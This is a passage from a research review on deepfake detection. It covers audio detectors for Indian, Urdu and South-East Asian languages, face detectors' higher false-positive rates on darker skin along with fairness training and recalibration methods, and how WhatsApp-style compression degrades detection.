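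When trained only on English, SATYAM had an EER of 7.4% on Indian speech, lower than the 12.5% AASIST had after training on Indian speech. Starting from models pretrained on a lot of varied speech can therefore help as much as training on local fakes. The best results came from doing both. SATYAM's errors were fairly even across languages, from 2.3% in Hindi to 4.1% in Tamil, and its EER was 7.4% on noisy recordings with unfamiliar codecs. However, it is slow, taking about eight seconds on an A100, an expensive data-centre chip.

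All of these numbers should be read with caution because the scoring may contain a mistake. Girish and colleagues also tested whether seven general-purpose audio models could tell real clips from fake ones without training for the task. The models' EERs ran from 88.6% to 98.3%, which the team treats as poor performance. But as with AASIST on Bengali clips, swapping the "real" and "fake" answers would reverse the result. The model at 98.3% would have an EER of 1.7%, better than SATYAM's, and an untrained model is unlikely to separate codec fakes that well. Phukan and colleagues, who are largely the same team, report a similar pattern in South-East Asian languages. Another group should repeat the main experiments before anyone relies on them.

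### How much local speech does a detector need?

The largest improvement comes from *SEA-Spoof*, the dataset in Hindi, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The detector MoLEx had an EER of 43.8% on this dataset after English training, and 0.2% after further training on its roughly 440,000 training clips. On commercial fakes alone, the EER fell from 61.4% to 0.28%. Malay went from the second-easiest of the six languages to the hardest, with an EER of 1.35%, while the other five were at or below 0.11%.

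The further training made MoLEx worse at detecting fake speech in English, raising its EER on the English benchmark ASVspoof 5 from 1.25% to 5.6%. Neural networks commonly lose some of their earlier ability when they are trained on new material without revisiting the old. Mixing English clips into the further training might prevent this, but *SEA-Spoof* leaves that experiment to future work.

The 0.2% is also a best case, because the training and test clips came from the same 14 generators and the same collections of real speech. Ciobanu and colleagues found that detectors with near-perfect scores under such conditions did much worse when the sources and generators changed. A detector trained on *SEA-Spoof* could also learn to treat a foreign accent as a sign of fakery, because some of the dataset's fakes were deliberately made by cloning the voices of non-native speakers. It could then wrongly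 flag real people who speak Malay or Thai as a second language.

A stricter test is to run a detector on a language it was not trained on. Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on some of the six languages in *SEA-Spoof* and tested them on the rest, using every possible combination. They built the detectors on six pretrained speech models. The table gives the average EER across those models, before and after a correction they propose.

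| Languages in training | Languages left out | EER | EER with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 14.7% | 12.4% |

The best speech model, MMS, did much better than these averages. Its EER was 1.5% when one language was missing from training and 10.1% when five were missing.

The choice of training languages also matters. When trained on two languages from the same region, such as Thai and Vietnamese, the detector built on the speech model XLS-R had an average EER of 10.8% on the other four languages. The average was 3.0% when one training language came from South Asia and the other from South-East Asia. Kim and colleagues conclude that errors grow with the distance between languages, as measured by a program that identifies spoken languages.

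Differences in the data other than language could also explain these results. *SEA-Spoof* lists ten open-source generators, four of which made fakes only in Hindi, Tamil or both. Those two languages also had their own extra source of real speech. A detector trained on Thai and tested on Hindi is therefore tested on new generators and new recordings as well as a new language. Adding training languages also increases the number of training clips. Collecting speech in a varied set of languages still makes sense, but the cause of the results remains uncertain.

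The correction in the last column needs no speech from the new language. It uses real speech in the training languages to learn weights, W, that predict a clip's general speech features, x, from the numbers that describe its language, g. It then subtracts the prediction, leaving x − gW. Ideally, this removes what marks the speech as Thai without removing what marks it as fake. The correction improved the average result in every row, but training on a single language still left an error rate of about one in eight.

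*SpeechFake* (2025), a dataset covering 46 languages, comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Detectors trained on English and Chinese, with samples from every generator in the test, still did worse in other languages, particularly French and Hindi. With longer training, a detector built on a multilingual speech model generally did well, while the AASIST detector still showed a clear gap between languages. French has plenty of recordings, so this is another case where a language's resources don't predict how well detectors work in it.

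Phukan and colleagues tried mixing languages during training. Their codec benchmark, SEA-CF, covers the same six languages as *SEA-Spoof*. AASIST trained on English and Chinese codec fakes had an EER of 6.8% on those languages and 28.1% on SEA-CF. Adding SEA-CF to the training data lowered the EER on SEA-CF to 15.7% and raised it on English and Chinese only to 8.2%.

That is still a high error rate, and again a better-equipped detector did better with the same data. GARUDA, which was designed for the purpose, combines Whisper with a speaker-recognition model and a small language model. Its stronger version had an EER of 2.8% on SEA-CF, and 3.2% on fakes from codecs absent from its training data. With only a quarter of the training data, the EER was 8.3%, so the amount of data matters. GARUDA took 1.2 seconds, compared with 12.3 for a much larger audio model, which should make it more practical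 for organisations without expensive hardware.

Designing a model for local languages was not enough by itself. Phukan and colleagues also further trained SeaLLMs-Audio-7B, a general audio model made for South-East Asia. Its EER on SEA-CF was 9.6%, compared with 7.0% for Qwen2-Audio, a general model without that regional focus.

### Urdu and Indian English

Smaller teams can apparently achieve low error rates with far fewer clips. Owais, Jadoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Audio Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, started with 6,793 Urdu clips, half real and half fake. A detector based on the small version of Whisper had an EER of 15.9%. They then added real recordings from other public collections and made more fakes, bringing the total to 20,383 clips, and the EER dropped to 0.5%.

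It is hard to know how much of this improvement would carry over to a voice message from a stranger. The added fakes came from the same generators as the original ones. Owais and colleagues also drew a new test set from the enlarged collection, so about two thirds of its clips probably came from the added material. If the added real recordings differ from the added fakes in some incidental way, a detector could sort them by that difference.

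Another result from Owais and colleagues adds to the doubt. When the input to a simpler detector emphasised the frequencies that matter most to human hearing, its EER fell from 17.9% to 0.5% on the enlarged data. When the input treated all frequencies equally, the EER rose from 19.4% to 25.1%. They argue that the first kind of input suits the sounds of Urdu better. That might explain why the first version did better than the second, but not why the second got worse with three times as much data.

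Local training can matter even when everyone speaks English. *IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) addresses the lack of data from Indian speakers of English. The dataset has 27 hours of real and fake speech from 50 people, 38 men and 12 women. The real voices come largely from YouTube, and the fakes were made with commercial tools such as ElevenLabs and Amazon Polly. Unlike many such datasets, it has no speaker in both the training and test sets.

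The detector RawNet3 had an EER of 6.1% on IndieFake after training on it, compared with 40.2% after training on ASVspoof 2021, a much larger English benchmark. When trained on IndieFake and tested on ASVspoof 2021, its EER was 46.2%. As with the codec fakes, training on either dataset did not prepare the detector for the other. Training on ASVspoof 2021 first and then on IndieFake gave an EER of 13.0% on IndieFake, about twice that of training on IndieFake alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the later training does not fully undo the effect of the benchmark's imbalance, since about 95% of its clips are fake.

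The study also tested detectors trained on each dataset on the In-the-Wild recordings, which feature neither dataset's speakers. RawNet3's error rate was 21.0% after training on IndieFake and 49.7% after training on the benchmark, but two of the five detectors did worse after training on IndieFake. Training on a small local dataset can therefore work better than training on a large standard one, depending on the detector. It is unclear how much of this comes from accent, because the recordings and generators also differ.

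### A commercial detector in four Indian languages

In November 2026 the company Neural Defend published what look like the best results yet for Indian languages. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's detector missed 17 of IndicSynth's 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. The company says it did not tune the detector for any of the benchmarks.

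Neural Defend sells this detector. The test contained no real speech, so, like the LRLspoof results, it can't show how often the detector flags real speech as fake. The paper acknowledges this but also tells potential customers that the detector catches voice clones in these four languages "almost without exception".

Another of the company's tests provides better evidence for Hindi. It used recordings of public figures from seven social media platforms, including 292 real clips and 358 fakes in Hindi. ARCAS passed all but one of the real Hindi clips but caught only 79% of the fakes, and its EER was 15.2%. On the English clips in the same collection, it caught 82% of the fakes, with an EER of 9.1%. Hindi speakers are therefore not much worse off than English speakers with this detector, but both are far worse off than the IndicSynth result suggests.

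If the Hindi rates held in the thousand-clip example, ARCAS would catch about 16 of the 20 fakes and wrongly flag three or four of the 980 real clips. Most of its warnings would be right, unlike those of either detector in that example. But the false-positive rate is based on only one error in 292 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be close to 2%, which would mean about 19 false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not help much with the fakes it missed, because half of the missed fakes across all the languages on those platforms scored below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

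The false-positive rate for Tamil, Bengali and Telugu is still unknown, and it would be unsafe to assume that it matches the rate in Hindi. On audiobook speech in eight European languages, ARCAS wrongly flagged 22.3% of the real Polish clips but less than 5% of the real clips in every other language. This problem could not have been seen from its detection rate for fakes, which was higher in Polish than in most of the other languages.

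### What the datasets leave out

Training data remains scarce outside English and Chinese. In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) examined 39 datasets and found that 25 cover a single language, mostly English or Chinese, while six cover two languages and eight cover more. Only 19 report both the number of speakers and their gender, and few report age, accent or ethnicity. Researchers therefore can't use most of these datasets to test whether a detector works less well for, say, older women with a rural accent.

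Local datasets also tend to take their real voices from the same few sources. The IndicSUPERB phone recordings supply the real speech for IndicSynth, for Indic-CodecFake and for the Hindi and Tamil parts of SEA-CF. A detector trained on one of these datasets and tested on another would appear to be tested on new data, even though the real voices came from the same project. Similarly, Mozilla's Common Voice is the largest source of real speech in *SEA-Spoof*. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), which describes a detection contest, notes that many participants may already have trained on parts of Common Voice. Staněk and colleagues found this kind of overlap throughout the field and argue that it makes detectors look more robust than they are.

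In both of those collections, volunteers read sentences from a screen. People who send voice notes hesitate, interrupt themselves and switch between languages, and a detector trained only on read speech may handle this poorly. Not every dataset has this limitation, since *SEA-Spoof* adds some conversational speech and IndieFake uses interviews and public speeches.

A more basic weakness of codec benchmarks is that their fakes are copies of real recordings, in which the speaker says exactly what they originally said. Detecting such a copy means detecting the codec, which is useful only while codec traces indicate deception. Labels for these copies already differ between datasets. Selvarajan and colleagues count about 19,300 genuine recordings in ASVspoof 5 that have passed through the codec EnCodec, about half of them after MP3 compression. ASVspoof 5 labels these recordings real, whereas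 Indic-CodecFake labels genuine recordings passed through the same codec fake. If phone networks or messaging apps adopt neural codecs to save bandwidth, a detector trained with Indic-CodecFake's labeling could start flagging ordinary calls.

Consent is also a problem. IndieFake includes politicians and celebrities whose voices Kumar and colleagues took from YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence. In one case, they cloned an actor's voice to give a lecture on astrophysics. The licence lets others reuse the video, but it doesn't show that the actor agreed to a voice clone or to its release in a public dataset. Girish and colleagues made no new recordings and followed IndicSUPERB's licence, but that doesn't show that the volunteers agreed to have their speech altered and released this way either.

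Researchers can avoid this by asking people for consent. For *BabelFake*, a multilingual set of fake videos with sound, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded participants who had agreed to appear in it. This takes more work than downloading clips, and it probably limits how many people and languages one team can cover. For languages with few recordings, the only alternative to a small dataset with proper consent may be no dataset.

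Few of these experiments have included African languages. Liu and colleagues' voice-conversion test included Hausa, but the work on local training has concentrated on South and South-East Asia. The codec method would be a fairly easy way to start elsewhere, because it needs only real recordings, not a voice generator for the language. Common Voice already has almost as much data for Dagbani as for Hindi, measured by download size. Training a detector on codec copies of those recordings would at least expose it to real Dagbani speech, but someone would still have to test it on convincing Dagbani fakes and on the voice notes that people in northern Ghana actually send.

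## Are face detectors less accurate on darker skin?

In most tests, detectors wrongly flag real faces as fake more often when the skin is darker, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. But the pattern depends on the detector. Some miss fakes of African faces more often than other fakes, and wrongly flag real Asian women more often than anyone else. Researchers have compared people by skin tone or race but rarely by where they live, so these tests are weaker evidence about people in Ghana or India than they seem.

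### Two audits from 2021

Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, tested three detectors on faces labelled Caucasian, African, Asian or Indian. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, the laboratory dataset from 2019, and added "blended images" for some versions. These are fakes made by pasting the face from one photo onto a similarly shaped face in another. The real test faces came from public photo collections with race labels, and Trinh and Liu made the fake ones by blending pairs of faces of the same race and gender.

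They ended up with five versions of the detectors. Here are the results for three of them.

| Detector | Measure | Caucasian | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Real faces flagged | 27.4% | 38.4% | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| Xception | Fakes caught | 68.7% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 81.2% |
| Xception with blended images | Real faces flagged | 8.8% | 9.9% | 16.5% | 10.4% |
| Xception with blended images | Fakes caught | 90.7% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
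| Face X-Ray with blended images | Real faces flagged | 11.8% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Face X-Ray with blended images | Fakes caught | 91.0% | 86.5% | 91.2% | 90.2% |

The plain Xception detector was more likely to label African faces as fake than other faces, whether they were real or fake. Training it on blended images improved the results for every group, but African faces then had the highest rate of missed fakes and Asian faces the highest false-positive rate. This version flagged 22.4% of real Asian women's faces as fake, compared with 6.8% of real Caucasian men's faces.

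The largest gap in error rate between groups in this study, 10.7 percentage points, is easy to misread. Plain Xception made the most errors on Caucasian women (31.3%) and the fewest on African women (20.6%), yet it wrongly labelled 40.3% of real images of African women as fake, more than for any other group. Its overall error rate for African women can still be low because, judging by the published rates, about 92% of their test images were fake, and a detector that tends to label images fake will be right about most of them.

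For *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) paid 3,011 people in five US cities to talk on camera. Eight raters judged each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, where type I is the palest. Videos of these people made up almost half of the hidden test set for a public contest, the DeepFake Detection Challenge, so the team could compare the five winning detectors by skin type on 4,945 videos.

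People with the two darkest skin types were about a third of the participants, but they appeared in 42% to 50% of the real videos that each winner labeled fake. If the contest videos had the same mix of people as the full dataset, the winners were roughly 1.4 to 2 times as likely to flag a real video of a dark-skinned person as one of a lighter-skinned person. All five winners wrongly flagged the same 38 real videos, 19 of which showed dark-skinned people.

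On a score that penalises confident mistakes most heavily, four of the five winners did worst on type VI, the darkest skin type. But errors did not rise steadily as skin got darker. For three of these four, scores on type IV, a brown skin type, were similar to or better than those on type I, the lightest.

### How 98% accuracy can hide a 20-point gap

Researchers now often measure these differences with the equalised-odds gap, which is the largest difference between groups in a detector's true-positive or false-positive rate:

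gap = the larger of (highest TPR − lowest TPR) and (highest FPR − lowest FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates within each group.

Suppose a detector checks 9,000 images of lighter-skinned people and 1,000 of darker-skinned people. Half of the images in each group are fake.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 4,500 | 500 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 45 (1%) | 105 (21%) |
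| Fake images | 4,500 | 500 |
| Fakes missed | 45 (1%) | 5 (1%) |

The detector makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images, so it is 98% accurate, and its overall false-positive rate is only 3%. But it wrongly flags 21% of real images of darker-skinned people as fake, compared with 1% for lighter-skinned people. This disparity barely affects the overall figures because only one in ten real images shows a darker-skinned person. The true-positive rate is 99% in both groups, so the equalised-odds gap is the 20-point difference in false-positive rates.

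A detector can have a small gap between groups and still perform badly. One that called every image fake would have a gap of zero. The gap is also unreliable for small groups, since a single mistake in a group with eight real images changes that group's false-positive rate by 12.5 percentage points.

### Results on the AI-Face benchmark

Detectors have become much more accurate on benchmarks since 2021, but large gaps remain. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, compared 11 detectors on 329,309 test images from AI-Face, a collection of real and AI-made faces with labels for skin tone and gender. They measured one gap across three bands of skin tone and another across six groups: women and men with light, medium or dark skin. These are the results for six of the detectors. (A higher AUC means better separation of real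 from fake.)

| Detector | Skin-tone gap | Gap by gender and skin tone | Real faces flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 98.6% |
| Xception | 8.8% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 98.6% |
| DAW-FDD | 14.1% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 97.8% |
| DAG-FDD | 6.6% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 98.8% |
| PG-FDD | 6.5% | 9.6% | 11.0% | 99.2% |
| Invariant learning (new) | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 99.4% |

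The first two are standard detectors, and the next three include measures meant to make them fairer. Those measures don't always work. Compared with plain Xception, DAW-FDD has a larger skin-tone gap and DAG-FDD has a larger gap across the six groups. The new method's 1.5% is also a gap across the six groups, so the comparable figure for EfficientNet-B4 is 17.6%, not 8.3%.

Skin tone isn't always the biggest problem either. Across five age bands, Xception's gap was 27.9% and DAW-FDD's was 45.5%.

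The new method's results probably overstate its performance somewhat. Ezeakunne and colleagues saved several versions of the detector during training and kept the one with the best fairness score, 6.09. Applying their formula to the published test results gives the same score, which suggests that they used the test images to choose the version. The effect may be small, because a version they rejected scored 6.35.

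They also report results separately for four older datasets. The new method had the smallest gap on each, but its gap ranged from 5.6% on one to 24.1% on FaceForensics++. AI-Face includes images from all four, so even these results don't show how the detectors perform on unfamiliar material. Some groups also seem to be tiny. On Celeb-DF, three different detectors had a gap of exactly 87.50%, and two others had gaps of 37.50% and 12.50%. These are all multiples of one eighth, so one group may have had only about eight real or eight fake images.

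### False alarms and missed fakes

A false positive can discredit someone who filmed real abuse, or give a politician an excuse to disown a real speech. A missed fake leaves the person it depicts without support when they say it isn't real.

Most of the evidence on darker skin points to false positives, meaning real faces flagged as fake. On AI-Face, dark-skinned women and men had the highest false-positive rates among the older detectors that Ezeakunne and colleagues examined by group. With EfficientNet-B4 the rate reached 33.0%, 24.1 points above the best-treated group's. Their main results give a gap of 17.6%, which conflicts with that 24.1-point difference because they define the gap so that it can't be smaller than the difference in false-positive rates. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *FairReL* that an ordinary Xception detector flagged real faces of Black women more than three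 times as often as those of white men.

In the thousand-clip example, a false-positive rate of 33.0% would mean about 323 false alarms among 980 real clips. At 8.9%, the rate for the group with the lowest rate, there would be about 87. Even if the detector caught all 20 fakes, only 6% of its warnings would be right at the higher rate, compared with 19% at the lower one. A fact-checker in a country where most people have dark skin would therefore find this detector much less useful than its average results suggest.

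The main exceptions are the Xception and Face X-Ray detectors that Trinh and Liu trained on blended images. They missed about 13% of fake African faces and 9% of fake Caucasian faces. Their false-positive rates for the two groups differed by only about one percentage point, so a buyer who asked only about false positives would not have noticed the gap in missed fakes.

### What might cause the gaps

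The most common explanation is that training data contains too few dark-skinned faces. Trinh and Liu labelled the people in FaceForensics++ by hand and found that 61.7% of the real videos showed Caucasian people and less than 5% showed African or Indian people. anlen and Wojciak's forensic experts described a similar imbalance in popular datasets and linked it to more false positives for underrepresented groups.

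But a shortage of training examples can't be the whole explanation. Plain Xception was trained on very few Indian faces, yet it separated real from fake better for Indian faces (AUC 0.84) than for Caucasian ones (0.79). Its AUC for African faces was 0.80, about the same as for Caucasian faces, but it gave both real and fake African faces higher scores, so more of the real ones crossed the threshold for being labelled fake.

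The dark-skinned groups had the highest false-positive rates even though neither was the smallest group in AI-Face's training data. The smallest of the six groups is light-skinned men, with about 4,600 images, and the largest is medium-skinned women, with about 485,000. The balance of real and fake images within each group may matter more than the group's size. If most of the dark-skinned faces in the training data are fake, a detector may learn to treat dark skin as evidence that an image is fake.

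Trinh and Liu suggest that a detector could similarly come to associate Asian women's features with fakery. In FaceForensics++, 40 of the 66 fakes that used an Asian woman's face placed it on a Caucasian woman, and few placed it on another Asian woman. In a sample of a million blended images, about 65% combined faces of different races or genders. The explanation is plausible, but they did not retrain the detectors on same-race swaps to see whether the false positives disappeared.

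Ezeakunne and colleagues attribute the higher error rates on dark skin to skin texture. They made heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected each detector's score. For real faces, these were broad areas of skin for EfficientNet-B4 and DAG-FDD, and a narrow band around the mouth for the new detector. The published maps show only one image per group, though the team says the new detector's pattern recurred in other samples. In the maps, skin affected the older detectors' scores in every group, so this pattern doesn't explain why those detectors make more mistakes on dark skin.

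Another of the team's tests weakens the claim that the new detector ignores such cues. The team trained a simple program to guess a person's group from a detector's internal features. The program was right 41% of the time with the new detector's features and 22% with PG-FDD's, compared with 17% for always guessing the largest group. The new detector's features therefore still contain plenty of information about skin tone and gender, although its errors are spread more evenly across groups.

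Lu and colleagues offer a more specific version of the idea. Skin tone and face shape vary smoothly over large areas of an image, while many traces of forgery are small and local, such as the edge where a pasted face meets the original. A detector that averages over the whole image mixes the two. Their method separates coarse from fine detail and evens out group differences at each scale. It reduced differences in false positives between groups by about 10% compared with the leading fairness-aware detector, a fairly modest improvement.

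The main evidence doesn't support poor lighting as another explanation. Hazirbas and colleagues labelled the videos recorded in dim light, and four of the five contest winners scored slightly better on those than on the bright ones. The researchers did not report results for dark skin and dim light combined, where the problem would most likely appear.

Compression removes some of the fine traces that detectors rely on, and it may do more damage when a detector already struggles with a face. This seems to have happened with the Ghanaian politician's video, where both problems hindered WITNESS's experts. anlen and Wojciak don't say how much each contributed, or whether a less compressed copy would have given a clear answer. They also cite that YouTube video for an audio recording of Ghana's president, which a detector wrongly flagged and human experts cleared, so the two accounts may describe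 the same material.

Detectors did better on a second Ghanaian video, which showed a real speech that a vice-presidential candidate had disowned. Two expert teams ran detectors on the footage, and neither found signs of tampering (Agunwa and Cobbinah, 2025). Dark skin evidently doesn't always lead to a false alarm, but two cases are too few to show how often it does. Measuring the combined effect of skin tone and compression would require taking videos of lighter- and darker-skinned people, compressing each video to several quality levels, and comparing the detectors' errors.

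### Balanced sampling and fairness losses

The simplest remedy is balanced sampling, in which developers choose training images so that every group appears equally often. They either leave out images from large groups, which wastes data, or repeat images from small ones, which adds no new faces. Developers can also generate synthetic faces for the missing groups, but Brown and Russell (2026) warn in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* that the benefits may not carry over to real footage.

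Ezeakunne and colleagues measured the effect of balanced sampling by adding the parts of their method one at a time, using a smaller training set of 50,000 images.

| Training method | Skin-tone gap | Gap by gender and skin tone | Real faces flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 98.2% |
| Balanced sampling added | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 98.0% |
| Penalties for unequal treatment added | – | – | 100% | 93.9% |
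| Invariance penalty added | 2.0% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 98.3% |

Balanced sampling made the detector slightly fairer but slightly less accurate. Training reduces a number called the loss, which normally measures only how wrong the detector's scores are. The next step was a fairness loss, which adds a penalty for treating groups differently. One penalty was the difference between the highest and lowest group averages of the detector's scores on real faces, and another was the same difference for all faces, real and fake.

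With these penalties, the detector began labeling every image as fake. That treats all groups equally and makes the penalties very small, but it also makes the detector useless. The same thing happened with the full training data.

The invariance penalty prevented this. For each group, it measures whether multiplying all the detector's raw scores by a number w slightly different from 1 would reduce the loss. If L_k(w) is the loss for group k after this change, the penalty is the sum over the groups of

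(slope of L_k at w = 1)².

The penalty is zero only when no group would benefit from rescaled scores. Before each training step, the method also looks for the way of combining the six groups that makes their losses differ most, and applies the penalty to those combinations. Combining the groups worked better than keeping them separate, which left a skin-tone gap of 3.4%.

*Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2023) introduced two fairness losses that take another approach, DAG-FDD and DAW-FDD. DAG-FDD needs no information about anyone's race or gender. It trains on the average loss among the worst-scoring share of images, α. If α is 10%, only the tenth of the images with the highest losses counts. In symbols, it minimises

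λ + (1/α) × average of max(loss − λ, 0),

where the best λ is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest. A group that makes up more than a share α of the data can't do badly without raising this number. Smaller groups have no such protection. DAW-FDD uses group labels and applies the same idea both between groups and within each one.

Results are mixed on whether making a detector fairer reduces its accuracy, as researchers generally expect. Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, trained and tested several methods on FaceForensics++. An ordinary Xception detector had an AUC of 92.7%, and its false-positive rates for racial groups differed from its overall rate by a total of 19.8 points. DAW-FDD, a fairness method, improved these figures to 97.5% and 5.4 points. On AI-Face, however, DAW-FDD had a lower AUC and a larger skin-tone gap than ordinary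 Xception. Buyers therefore can't rely on a method's name or a single test to tell whether it will help.

One pass through the training data took 1 hour 30 minutes with the new invariant method and 7 hours 20 minutes with PG-FDD, compared with 1 hour 15 minutes with Xception.

### Recalibration without retraining

Newsrooms and platforms that buy a detector usually can't retrain it, but they can adjust the scores it produces. Brown and Russell propose three ways to do this.

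The first gives each demographic group its own threshold. A program tries many thresholds for each group on images already labeled real or fake, and keeps the combination that gives the worst-off group the highest accuracy. Before every check, someone has to decide which group the person belongs to, which is awkward and may be unlawful in some countries.

The second method doesn't use those labels. A face-recognition model turns each face into 512 numbers, and a clustering program groups faces that look alike into six, eight or ten clusters, each with its own threshold.

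The third, which Brown and Russell call Face-Feature Tuning, doesn't divide faces into groups. A small neural network uses the 512 numbers and the detector's original score to produce a corrected score. If the detector tends to score a certain kind of face too high, the network learns to lower the score for similar faces. On the OpenForensics dataset, for both detectors they tried, this gave the best overall accuracy and the best accuracy for the worst-off of 14 gender and ethnicity groups. But the network learned its corrections from images in the same collection, and Brown and Russell think the simpler thresholds may be more robust when the data changes a lot.

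Separate thresholds can fix a detector like plain Xception, which separated real from fake African faces well enough but scored them all too high. They can't fix a detector that separates real from fake poorly. In the 10,000-image example, suppose a higher threshold for darker-skinned people cut their false positive rate from 21% to 1% but raised the share of missed fakes from 1% to 15%. Total errors in the group would fall from 110 to 80, but the detector would miss 75 fakes of people in the group instead of 5. People worried about fake sexual images might reasonably prefer the original threshold.

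### Skin tone is a weak stand-in for geography

Many researchers label skin tone instead of race because raters disagree about race and because racial categories don't match appearance. *AI-Face* (2024) notes that African and African-American people may look alike but have different racial labels. For the same reason, skin-tone labels can't distinguish people in Accra from people in Atlanta, even though their phones, apps and internet connections may be very different.

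The skin-tone scales are also coarse. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to judge how easily skin burns, and Hazirbas and colleagues point out that three of its six types cover white skin and only one covers black skin. AI-Face uses the ten-step Monk scale, which has more dark tones. (Ezeakunne and colleagues call AI-Face's scale Fitzpatrick, apparently by mistake.) But AI-Face merges steps 7 to 10 into one "dark" group, so its results can't show whether detectors are less accurate on the darkest faces than on the rest.

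Grouping people by skin tone can also hide who a detector wrongly flags most often. In Trinh and Liu's study, a detector trained on blended images did worst on Asian women, many of whom would fall into a light or medium skin-tone band.

Their study is also the only one of these audits with separate results for Indian faces. All five detector versions wrongly flagged a higher share of real Indian faces than of real Caucasian faces, by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, and four of the five also caught a higher share of the Indian fakes. Three versions had higher false positive rates for African faces than for Caucasian faces, and two had slightly lower rates. These detectors are old, and many of the real photographs came from a collection of celebrity pictures. Hazirbas and colleagues filmed all their participants in the United States. None of these audits gives separate results for people filmed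 in Africa or South Asia, let alone on the phones most people there use.

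## Can detectors still read a file after WhatsApp has compressed it?

Compression usually makes detectors miss more fakes and less often makes them flag real files as fake. Depending on the detector, the share of fakes caught may barely change or fall almost to zero. Some image tests sent files through WhatsApp itself, but the main tests of speech and video used substitutes for it.

WhatsApp doesn't regularly publish user numbers by country, but commonly quoted estimates are about half a billion people in India, well over 100 million in Brazil, around 100 million in Indonesia and roughly 50 million in Nigeria. Many of these users get news, family photos and voice messages mainly through the app, so a detector that works only on original files is of little use to them.

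### What a clip loses on the way

Suppose someone makes a fake video of a politician and posts it on a social network. A viewer saves it and forwards it on WhatsApp, and later somebody films it playing on a friend's phone.

| Step | What happens | What a detector can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Making | The generator writes the original file | Nothing yet |
| Upload | The platform converts the format and often drops the metadata | Information about which program made the file |
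| Resizing | Software merges neighbouring pixels | Pixel-level patterns left by the generator |
| Re-encoding | Software compresses the picture and sound | Faint detail and high-pitched sound |
| Forwarding | The app can pass on the same compressed file, but saving and re-uploading it compresses it again | Little, or another round of detail |
| Screen recording | The phone captures the display and compresses the result | Signs of how earlier software saved the file |
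| Filming or replaying | A second device captures light from the screen and sound from the loudspeaker | Much of the remaining fine detail, now mixed with glare, screen patterns and echo |

For still images, social networks generally convert the format, shrink anything above a size limit, sharpen or otherwise enhance the picture, and compress it as a JPEG, according to Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts*. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 weights, from broad shading to the finest detail. It then divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result:

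stored value = round(weight ÷ step size).

With a step size of 20, a weight of 124 becomes 6, which the viewer's phone turns back into 120. A weight of 7 becomes 0 and can't be recovered. Fine detail usually has small weights and large step sizes, so it disappears first, and many traces of AI generation are fine detail.

Compression can also make the edges of the blocks faintly visible, and Li, Tao and colleagues argue that these edges resemble traces of forgery. They could cause detectors to flag compressed real photos as fake, but in most of the measurements the bigger problem is that detectors miss compressed fakes.

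### Edited photos sent through WhatsApp

The clearest WhatsApp results come from *SDiFL* (Su, Tan and Huang, 2025), which tested programs that mark the edited part of a photo, using both the original files and copies sent through WhatsApp. The table gives F1 scores before and after WhatsApp compression, with a column for each of four standard collections of edited photos. A score of 1 means the program marked exactly the edited pixels, and 0 means it found none of them.

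| Program | Columbia | NIST16 | DSO | CASIA1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.807 → 0.747 | 0.362 → 0.383 | 0.910 → 0.389 | 0.693 → 0.664 |
| CAT-Net | 0.792 → 0.920 | 0.301 → 0.201 | 0.478 → 0.022 | 0.703 → 0.420 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.677 → 0.687 | 0.305 → 0.138 | 0.262 → 0.171 | 0.432 → 0.338 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.866 → 0.842 | 0.298 → 0.295 | 0.200 → 0.183 | 0.627 → 0.574 |
| IF-OSN | 0.713 → 0.727 | 0.331 → 0.313 | 0.445 → 0.340 | 0.509 → 0.478 |
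| CoDE | 0.881 → 0.883 | 0.420 → 0.420 | 0.380 → 0.377 | 0.723 → 0.697 |
| SDiFL (new) | 0.901 → 0.896 | 0.503 → 0.496 | 0.402 → 0.402 | 0.732 → 0.705 |

WhatsApp compression changed the score by less than 0.05 in 17 of the 28 comparisons. But on DSO, TruFor was by far the best program on original files and slightly worse than SDiFL on WhatsApp copies. SDiFL's score did not change.

CAT-Net looks for traces of earlier compression, so it makes sense that compressing a file again can interfere with its detection. Its score on DSO fell almost to zero. Its higher score on Columbia is harder to explain.

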